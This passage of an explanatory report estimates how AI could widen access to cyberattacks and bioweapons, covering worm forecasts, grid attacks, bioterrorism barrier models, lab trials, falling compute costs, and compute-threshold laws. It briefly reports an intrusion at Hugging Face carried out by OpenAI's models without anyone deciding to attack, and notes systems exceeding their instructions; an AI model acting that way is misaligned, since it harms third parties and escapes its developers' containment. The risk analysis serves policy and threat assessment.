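Halstead and Righetti then asked what would happen if an AI model with open weights and no safeguards enabled a quarter of lone professionals to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. They estimated that the first major worm alone would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage.

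The result depends heavily on how much else the AI can do. A worm needs more than an exploit, and the authors' median estimate is that a lone professional has an 8% chance of managing the other tasks. Multiplying their medians for this class, and ignoring any help that other classes get, gives these chances of an attack in a year:

- With no further progress in AI: 0.1% × 8% × 85% = 0.007%
- If AI helps with the exploit only: 25% × 8% × 85% = 1.7%
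- If AI also makes the other tasks easy: 25% × 85% = 21%

The same calculation for the most capable states gives 2.9%. Lone professionals would therefore remain a smaller threat than those states if they had help only with the exploit, but would be a threat about seven times larger if they had help with every task. Halstead and Righetti think a model good enough to develop elite exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too, since both depend on general coding ability.

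Even 21% may be too low, because the formula treats a class in which a quarter of the members are capable as if there were a 25% chance that all of them are. If a quarter of the 1.9 willing attackers are capable, there are 0.47 capable, willing attackers on average, and the chance of at least one is 38%.

The survey is a weak basis for precise numbers. Its first round had 8 experts and 13 forecasters. The estimates of willingness and capability come from the second round, which only 4 experts answered. Halstead and Righetti recruited the experts largely because they were available.

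The survey also asked about the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. On the assumption that AI had made elite exploits available to a quarter of lone professionals, the median expert's answer rose 3.5-fold to 41%, and the median forecaster's rose threefold to 15%. Expected damage from all worms rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for the experts, and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the forecasters. Halstead and Righetti find the starting damage figures implausible, because the two big attacks since 2009 suggest only about $1 billion a year. The proportional increases seem more useful than the dollar amounts.

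### The year the price fell to zero

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published several of the NSA's hacking tools. Exploits that were probably worth millions of dollars became free to anyone with an internet connection, which made the leak something close to an experiment. If price had been the only obstacle to using them, a wave of attacks by hobbyists and criminals should have followed.

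Within about two months, North Korea had released WannaCry and Russia had released NotPetya, both worms that used the leaked tools. No hobbyist, lone professional or criminal group is known to have launched a comparable attack with them. An unidentified developer released EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the tools, but it had no destructive component and the developer shut it down within a few weeks. Free exploits therefore led to very serious attacks, but the attackers were states that already had most of the other skills needed. Even North Korea's hackers made many errors in WannaCry, including a kill switch that let a researcher halt most of the damage after seven hours.

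The experiment was short. Microsoft had already released a fix, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that the tools would have worked for only about three months. Hobbyists might have done more with a year, or with exploits that nobody could yet defend against. Between 1998 and 2005, when computers were much less secure, individuals regularly launched worms, and four to nine of the major attacks in that period were meant to be destructive.

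Organised attackers who can afford to develop a worm often have good commercial reasons not to. WannaCry's ransom accounts received only $250,000, whereas North Korea used targeted attacks to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and as much as $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. The Ukrainian criminals behind an earlier worm, Conficker, couldn't safely use it because it had spread so widely and attracted so much attention.

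### Attackers who avoid unnecessary work

Criminals don't necessarily adopt a new capability as soon as they can pay for it. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2022), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that developing a new exploit has a large fixed cost, so attackers who target many machines at once keep using an old one as long as it works well enough. Their model predicts these attackers will usually exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. Records of real mass attacks matched all three predictions.

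In a simplified form, an attacker should switch to a new exploit when:

Extra victims × profit per victim > cost of the new exploit

Suppose that an old exploit works on 5% of a million computers and a new one would work on 6%. At a profit of $1 per victim, the 10,000 extra victims would earn the attacker another $10,000. If the new exploit costs $20,000 to develop, the attacker keeps the old one, even if they can easily afford the new one. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the attacker switches.

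Whether attackers adopt a new tool therefore often depends on whether the extra profit exceeds its cost, rather than on whether they can afford it. Criminals could leave an affordable capability unused for years. A modest fall in cost could then make new exploits worthwhile for many attackers at once. Faster patching could have the same effect, because old exploits would stop working sooner. The theory fits criminals who attack in bulk better than it fits a state with one particular target.

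This is at least consistent with what some practitioners expect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, predicted in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that AI would amplify familiar tactics rather than create a new class of attack.

### Why a grid attack needs an organisation

The worm study found one step that was much harder than the rest, but other attacks may not have such a step. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion of economic damage, which would require cutting off power to about 100 million people for around a week. The worst cyberattack on a grid so far caused roughly a ten-thousandth of that disruption.

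GovAI examined attacks that physically damage important equipment and attacks that cause a spreading blackout and then keep the power off. It found no single technical bottleneck in either type. The main constraint appears to be operational capacity, because attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets.

A compute-cost estimate could be badly misleading here. At the upper BIS price of $10,000 per attempt with Mythos Preview, one attempt on each of a hundred targets would cost $1 million. A crime syndicate could pay that and still lack most of what GovAI thinks the attack requires. Doubling its compute budget would not give it the specialists or the organisation to coordinate a hundred intrusions.

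GovAI thinks the risk of retaliation or escalation makes states that may already have the capacity for such an attack much less willing to launch one outside an active conflict. It is therefore unclear whether cheaper AI would change the risk from these states much. An AI system that enabled unskilled people to cause $100 billion of damage through the grid would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere first, so GovAI considers the scenario a poor trigger for costly precautions. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage look qualitatively easier and may be a more useful warning threshold.

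### Biology, where the advice is almost free

A cyberattack can use a lot of compute, but much of the concern about AI and biological weapons is about advice, which uses little. A thousand answers of a thousand tokens each would cost $15 at $15 per million output tokens. Almost every adult with an internet connection could afford that, so the cost does almost nothing to narrow down who could misuse a model.

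Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, looked instead at what stops individuals and very small groups from causing an epidemic with an engineered virus. He identifies three barriers:

- They would have to know which pathogens could cause an epidemic.
- They would need specialised laboratory skills to make one.
- They would have to plan and carry out an attack without anybody stopping them.

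Future AI systems could lower each barrier by finding or spreading dangerous information, coaching someone in the laboratory, or helping with the planning.

His model is a fuller version of the actor count. It starts with the number of people at different levels of scientific training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those the authorities or others would stop, and how many would try. It also includes the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths, but not the cost of compute.

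| Median estimate (90% range) | Without the new AI capabilities | With AI coaching for laboratory work and planning |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

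The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold, probably because the added people belong to groups whose members are less likely to attempt an attack. Righetti puts that likelihood at well below one in a million per person per year. Since he gives an attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, his figures imply roughly one attack every twenty years, even with nearly a million capable people. The expected death toll is high because a single epidemic might kill 2.5 million people.

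Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their review is a reassuring check on the reasoning, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation because they had seen the analysis first. Attacks of this kind have been so rare that there is little historical evidence to test either set of estimates against.

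### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Righetti's scenario assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. A laboratory trial can test this kind of assumption much better than a written exam can. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus.

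About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%), which was nearly the same size. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even slightly reduced the chance of success.

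The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI, calculated from the numbers of people who finished, runs from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about seven. A ten-point rise is therefore unlikely, at least for similar participants using those models.

A trial of 153 people can't rule out a smaller effect, which could still matter a great deal. Righetti estimates that about 20 million people have science or engineering degrees and that 1% of them could make a virus without AI. If AI raised this to 3%, another 400,000 people would have the skill, and a trial of that size would almost certainly miss the change.

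The trial also tested only the laboratory work. The participants didn't have to choose a pathogen, obtain materials in secret or avoid the police, all of which could make a real attack harder. But a determined attacker might spend much longer on the work than a volunteer would, and could use a better model. No comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published.

### Specialised biological models

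Besides chatbots, the AI systems that matter in biology include models trained directly on biological data, such as protein sequences and structures, to predict how a molecule will behave or to suggest new molecules. These models can be very good at one task without learning unrelated subjects such as law or programming, so they often need far less training compute than a general-purpose model.

Training AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, took a millionth of the compute in the 10^26 FLOP example, which would cost about $205 at the same chip price and utilisation. That figure excludes the research that produced the method, the failed experiments and the decades of laboratory work behind the training data. But analysts who looked only for expensive training runs could easily miss a specialised model, so some laws set a lower compute threshold for biological models.

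Specialised models seem more relevant to finding dangerous pathogens than to Righetti's other two barriers. If AI lowered that barrier as well as the other two, his estimate of expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year, with a range of 3,000 to 984,000.

A low training cost doesn't mean that many people could use such a model to cause harm. Its output is a prediction or a design, and somebody has to understand it, make the molecule or organism and check that it works. The model would probably mainly help people who already have advanced training. In the actor-count model, a specialised tool might therefore raise the chance of success and the damage for a small group of actors, while a chatbot that teaches laboratory skills would increase the number of capable actors.

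### When AI supplies the skill

These other barriers can also fall, because AI can replace skill as well as labour. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* argues that current models already let more people launch attacks, and that future ones will probably carry out larger parts of an attack by themselves. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) opens with a cybercriminal with limited technical skill who used AI in early 2025. It proposes splitting a threat into variables that analysts can measure repeatedly, so that they would notice when a barrier had changed, and uses AI-assisted phishing as its example.

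The worm study shows how quickly an estimate of a barrier can go out of date. Halstead and Righetti finished their survey in January 2026, when models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. The median expert expected AI to bring elite exploits within reach of a quarter of lone professionals in 2031 or 2032. The median forecaster expected this in 2029 or 2030. The report gives both years for each group. Mythos Preview appeared about three months after the survey. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative and find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of that level without safeguards would meet their standard.

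Since then, the open-weight GLM-5.3 has come close to Mythos Preview on one exploitation benchmark. That doesn't prove that AI has reached the standard, which concerns what moderately skilled people can achieve with a model's help. Nobody seems to have published a study that measures this. Anthropic's most impressive results came from expert teams with large compute budgets, and Halstead and Righetti note that none of the exploits the company has described meets all of their criteria.

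Replacing labour with AI can also quickly increase the number of actors able to reproduce a capability. The work behind an elite exploit costs several hundred thousand dollars in wages, which is well within a criminal group's budget. If an AI system could do it for $20,000, the price of Anthropic's OpenBSD search, the cost would be twice a lone professional's budget. If that cost then halved, it would be within reach of lone professionals, a class with 10,000 to 100,000 members. Software agents might eventually provide some of the operational capacity needed for a grid attack too, since a group that can't recruit a hundred specialists may be able to run a hundred copies of a model.

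A compute-cost estimate becomes more informative as AI systems carry out more of an attack themselves. If a system could carry out a whole attack unaided, compute would make up most of the attacker's costs, and comparing the compute cost with different actors' budgets would work almost as well as it did for code-breakers in 1996. At present the comparison works best for attacks that happen entirely on computers, and worst for those that need a laboratory, a supply of materials or people on the ground.

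Even then, somebody would normally have to want the attack to happen. The intrusion at Hugging Face was an exception, because OpenAI's models carried it out without anyone having decided to attack the company. The risk of such incidents depends on how many capable systems are running, how often they exceed their instructions, and how well their developers contain them, rather than on the share of people willing to attack.

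## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

A compute-cost estimate soon goes out of date because achieving the same result keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite these figures along with an example from language models. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. The ImageNet cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year, and the GPT-3 cost by a factor of about 3.2.

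Central estimates of how fast the cost of a given capability falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If the cost of a dangerous capability fell at a rate in that range, a criminal group might be able to afford in a few years what only a large company can afford today.

### Cheaper operations, and fewer of them

Training costs fall for two reasons. Better chips improve *hardware price-performance*, the number of operations that a dollar buys. Better methods improve *algorithmic efficiency*, so that a model needs fewer operations to reach the same performance. Pilz and colleagues combine the two in the term *compute efficiency*, which is the performance that a dollar of training compute buys. The two gains multiply:

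Yearly fall in cost = hardware factor × algorithmic factor

Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of hardware price-performance about every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a factor of 1.3 a year.

Algorithms have improved faster than hardware. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, or 1.7 a year. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have made compute 11 times cheaper over the same period, so the two together would have made matching AlexNet about 480 times cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the analysis to 2022 and found that the compute requirement had halved every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year.

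These rates nearly explain the ImageNet example. Together, the yearly factors of 2.5 and 1.4 cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which would reduce a cost of $1,000 to about $6 in four years.

The hardware factor is a long-run average, though, and an actor who rents chips may not benefit from it in a given year. H100 rental prices rose by 35% during 2026. If algorithms had cut the compute needed by a factor of three over the same period, the cost of a run on rented H100s would have fallen only 2.2-fold.

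### How leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

In the model that Pilz and colleagues propose, better compute efficiency has two effects:

- The *access effect*: a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it.
- The *performance effect*: a fixed budget buys higher performance.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example of the performance effect. The smaller version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, took the same amount of compute to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge.

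Efficiency gains make existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce and also let the leader get more from its budget, so a capability can spread without the leader losing its lead. Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on a training run, a smaller developer spends $10 million, and compute efficiency improves sixfold a year. The smaller developer can match the leader's model after 2.6 years, when efficiency has improved a hundredfold and made up for the difference in spending. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys as much performance as $100 billion would have bought at the start. The smaller developer keeps gaining new capabilities but stays 2.6 years behind.

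Large developers will therefore usually be the first to have a dangerous capability, though they may not notice it without thorough tests. By the time smaller developers can reproduce it, the large developers may have a more dangerous one. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before others can reproduce a capability the "critical period".

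The gap in this example stays constant under simplifying assumptions, and relaxing them can lengthen or shorten it. If budgets grow, the leader's probably grows fastest. The cost of the largest training runs has risen by a factor of 2.4 a year, and at that rate the leader in the example would be spending $13.8 billion after three years. A developer that still had $10 million would need 4.0 years to match the leader's newest model, instead of 2.6.

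Followers may also miss some of the improvements. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, information leaks or somebody else has the same idea.

Renting or downloading a model instead of training one shortens the gap. The gap can also shrink if performance reaches a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the richest developer now has hardly any advantage at that task. Some dangerous capabilities may have a practical ceiling too. If last year's model can already do everything an attack requires, an attacker gains little from a newer one.

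### From a rate of decline to a lead time

The *lead time* is the interval between the first demonstration of a capability and its coming within reach of a given class of actor. If the cost falls by the same factor every year and the actor's budget stays fixed, then:

Lead time in years = ln(cost now ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly factor of decline)

If a capability costs $100 million to train, the cost has to fall a hundredfold before an actor with $1 million can afford it. The table gives the lead time for four estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls, first with constant hardware prices and then with hardware improving by a factor of 1.3 a year.

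| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lead time from algorithms alone | Lead time with better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

With better hardware alone, the actor would have to wait almost 18 years.

The lead time usually depends less on the starting cost than on how fast compute requirements fall. As estimated earlier, a competent follower's compute bill for a 10^26 FLOP model could be from $250 million to $820 million. Using the higher figure instead of the lower adds 1.1 years to the lead time if requirements fall threefold a year, and only five months if they fall 16-fold. Raising the rate from threefold to 16-fold a year shortens the lead time in the hundredfold example by two and a half years. An analyst who wants a better estimate of the lead time should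 therefore usually refine the estimate of the rate first.

A growing budget shortens the lead time just as a faster fall in cost does. If the actor's budget doubles each year while the cost falls threefold, the gap between them shrinks sixfold a year, and the lead time drops from 4.2 years to 2.6.

The formula covers only actors who train their own model. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so an actor may be able to download a model with the capability long before they could afford to train one.

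### Where the rates come from

The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the results of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They then adapted a well-known formula for a model's error, which in simplified form is:

Error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The researchers let each parameter and token count for more every year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text than they actually were. This yearly increase measures how much the algorithms improved.

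On this measure, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months, or by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly factor between 1.8 and 5.3. The study covers only pre-training and leaves out reinforcement learning and other later stages that have since become important. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI reports that a critic of this assumption calculated that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

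A second study, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of sixfold a year. The researchers combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and assumed that it depends on training compute as follows:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k is the benefit of additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises while k stays the same, a model needs less compute for the same score:

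Yearly fall in compute needed = exp(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

To find k, the researchers needed families of models that one developer had trained by the same method at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. With their average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, the formula gives a factor of about six per year. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, using the original Llama gives 5, and using Llama 3.1 gives 20. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

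Allowing for statistical error, the estimates range from 1 to 50. At a factor of 50 a year, the lead time for a hundredfold gap would be 1.2 years. A factor of 1 means no progress, so the gap would close only if hardware became cheaper. Three model families from one company are too few to settle the question.

The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each of several scores on a general capability index, the analyst fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line gave the yearly fall in compute.

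The results for individual scores ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 30,000 a year, with the highest based on less than seven months of data. The weighted average was 57, rounded up to 60 in the title, and the median was 16. The median is probably the better figure because a few extreme results hardly affect it.

A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the high estimate. Later models can easily match an inefficient model with much less compute, which makes progress look fast. When the analyst removed both models, the weighted average was 44× per year and the median stayed at 16× per year. The commenter then withdrew the claim.

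Other objections are harder to dismiss. Newer models may score well because their developers trained them for the benchmarks, or because the questions leaked into their training data. The analysis also leaves out many closed models, whose training compute is unknown. Still, the two sides ended up with similar views. The commenter agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for followers, and forecast about a 13-fold fall over the following year.

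### Choosing a rate for a threat assessment

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and Besiroglu's team estimated how fast pre-training methods improved across the field, while MIRI estimated how cheaply a latecomer can reach a level of capability that others have already reached. MIRI's estimate is more relevant to the spread of a dangerous capability.

The measured rate also depends on the performance level the analyst picks. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that such estimates can vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Early models could reach an easy target just by using somewhat more compute, so later algorithms seem to have contributed little. Dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the most capable models, so the rates for hard targets are probably more relevant to them.

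Two authors who reviewed the evidence offer overall guesses. MIRI's analyst expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 2 and 200. Anson Ho, who led both of the studies above and wrote the Epoch AI review, suggests a 10-fold fall per year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 50, though he indicates that his answer could change from day to day. A 10-fold yearly fall would close a hundredfold gap in two years. Ho's range implies 1.2 to 6.6 years, and a more precise estimate of the lead time may not be justified at present.

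A rate near tenfold a year is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should have used compute about a million times as efficiently. Ho doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain such a gain. He thinks much of it comes from better training data, including text written by other AI models. In an early example of distillation, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute. An estimate that counts only the small model's compute will show a gain of more than thirtyfold, even though the larger model had to be trained first.

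A follower gets this saving only if it can get the data. A developer that can buy or collect outputs from a frontier model may see its costs fall at the higher rates. If the frontier companies shut it out, it would have to rely on public data and published methods, and its costs would probably fall more slowly. Two followers could therefore reach the same capability at quite different times, depending on their access.

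### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same percentage of compute for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against this. Ho and Besiroglu's rate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without some of the best-known innovations from those years, and found that together these innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9.

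They then compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

If this pattern continues, the efficiency gain depends heavily on the size of the training run:

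| Training compute | Estimated gain from algorithms over about a decade |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 20-fold |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study's figure for 2023 | 3,360-fold |

At the smaller scale, algorithms would have improved more slowly than hardware, which, under Moore's law, would become about 32 times as efficient in ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large compute budgets more than those with small ones.

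The extrapolation is bold because the largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results must be extended by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 compute levels. The researchers didn't test data improvements themselves, and they included no innovations after 2023. The finding that some gains grow with scale seems sounder than the figure of 3,360.

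"Small" also means something very different in this study than in a threat assessment. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 10^16 operations in 25 seconds. Reaching 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would cost about $27,000 at the November 2026 rent of $2.95 an hour. A criminal group with $1 million could buy nearly forty times as much compute, so it could take full advantage of the innovations in the study. It would be at a disadvantage only with methods whose benefits appear at much larger scales, which may include some developed since 2023.

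Scale also matters for the lead-time formula, which assumes a constant rate of decline. If compute requirements fall sixfold a year until the cost has dropped from $100 million to $10 million, and threefold a year after that, the actor with $1 million has to wait 3.4 years, rather than the 2.6 years implied by a constant sixfold rate.

A past rate may also be a poor predictor of next year's. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers with one further improvement, the mixture of experts, trained with more compute every year. The series appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A follower who wants to reproduce a current model already has the Transformer, so none of that 63% would reduce the compute they need.

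### The falling cost of use

Running costs fall at their own rate. A better way of running models can immediately lower the price of using existing models, whereas a better training method helps only when somebody trains a new one.

*The Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper by Gundlach and others, estimates how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. As quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, it considers only open models, to exclude the effect of competition, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. This leaves an improvement of around threefold a year from algorithms. Users also benefit from cheaper hardware, so if hardware prices fall by a factor of 1.3 a year, the price they pay would fall about fourfold a year.

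The AISI tests described earlier allow a rough check for cyber skills. The open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $46 per 100 million tokens, against $85 for the Claude models it matched. If the models need the same number of tokens, the price of that level of skill was falling about sixfold a year based on GLM-5.2's four-month lag on short tasks, but only about threefold based on its lag of almost seven months in the simulated network attacks. Both estimates are unreliable because each rests on one pair of models.

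The formula for lead time also works for running costs. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD with Mythos Preview cost just under $20,000. If costs fall threefold a year, a search of the same quality would come within a lone professional's $10,000 budget in about eight months, and within an amateur's $1,000 budget in 2.7 years. If they fall sixfold a year, it would take about five months and 1.7 years. These estimates assume that somebody sells access to a good enough model or publishes one.

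The cost of a task can rise even when the price per token falls. If the price per token halves but a newer model writes four times as much text before it answers, each attempt costs twice as much.

Some of the fall in training costs is also offset by a higher cost of use. *Reasoning models* work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but at substantially higher inference costs. This trade especially suits attackers if they use the model much less than a company would. Suppose that reasoning cuts the cost of training a capable model from $100 million to $10 million and adds $10 to each attempt at a task. A company would lose the saving after 9 million attempts, while an attacker who makes a thousand attempts would save $90 million on training and pay an extra $10,000 for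 use.

### GPT-2, a model its developer held back

GPT-2 is an early example of a language model that its developer treated as potentially dangerous and that others soon reproduced. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first released only smaller versions, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. Within months, graduate students had trained and published their own copy. OpenAI released the full model that November.

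Almost anyone can now afford to train a model the size of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. At twenty tokens per parameter, this takes 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 190 hours on one H100. At $2.95 an hour, that costs roughly $550, which is within the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker.

The case shows how little time a developer gains by withholding a model that others can afford to train. People outside the large companies could already get enough compute to copy GPT-2, so they didn't have to wait for costs to fall much. OpenAI had also been open about its methods, which spared the students most of the research. A developer that withheld a $200 million model today and kept its methods secret would probably gain more time.

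Little evidence has emerged that GPT-2 caused the harm OpenAI feared, but this doesn't show that cheap access to a dangerous capability is safe. GPT-2 may have written too badly to be useful to propagandists. They may already have had enough cheap human writers, or some may have used the model without anybody noticing. None of these explanations would give much reassurance about a model that could write working exploits.

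GPT-2 did not become a greater threat as it became cheaper to train. By the time a hobbyist could afford to train it, anyone who wanted machine-written text could buy far better output from a newer model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

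## Laws that sort AI developers by training compute or cost

Regulators who want developers to test powerful new AI models have to decide which models to cover before anyone knows what they can do. Several laws use a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute or a training compute cost above which a legal duty applies. A developer can calculate the amount in advance from the planned size of the model and its training data, so the duty can begin before training ends.

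*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as a way to pre-select models that might be dangerous, using training compute as a proxy for capability. Developers of those models then have extra duties, such as testing capabilities, reporting to a regulator or monitoring incidents.

### The main thresholds

| Law | What it counts | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
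|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | report to the federal government | revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | in force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines on modified models | more than a third of the original model's training compute | take on a provider's duties for the modification | in use, but not legally binding |
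| California SB 1047 | more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million; for fine-tuning such a model, at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million | safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly audits | vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 FLOP; for the heavier duties, also revenue above $500 million | publish information and report incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | in force since January 2026 |
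| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million; for a model distilled from such a model, more than $5 million | safety protocol, no release at unreasonable risk | replaced before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | same as SB 53 | similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | same as SB 53 | similar to SB 53, with outside audits | takes effect 1 January 2027 |

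A training run at the American limit of 10^26 FLOP costs $205 million at November 2026 chip prices, as calculated earlier. A run at the European limit costs about $21 million.

The 2023 order's limit for biological models corresponds to only $205,000 of compute. A lower limit made sense for specialised models, which need less compute. President Trump revoked the order, but its general limit remains in state law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois bill also uses that general limit.

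### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in almost the same words. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* concludes that a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too, if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there.

Each law has two levels of duty. California's, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer above 10^26 FLOP to publish basic information about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

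The 10^26 FLOP threshold includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which can now use a lot of compute. But the law probably doesn't cover a person who cheaply fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model. The result might count as a frontier model, because the total includes the original training. However, the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model, and someone who spends $45 on fine-tuning doesn't meet that definition.

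Illinois goes further than the others in checking compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and bars them from making the auditor's payment depend on the result. According to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same date as New York's.

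The federal government may still try to override these laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York and Illinois both completed their legislation after this one was issued. As of late 2026, no federal statute or court ruling appears to have overridden the state thresholds.

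### How New York moved from cost to revenue

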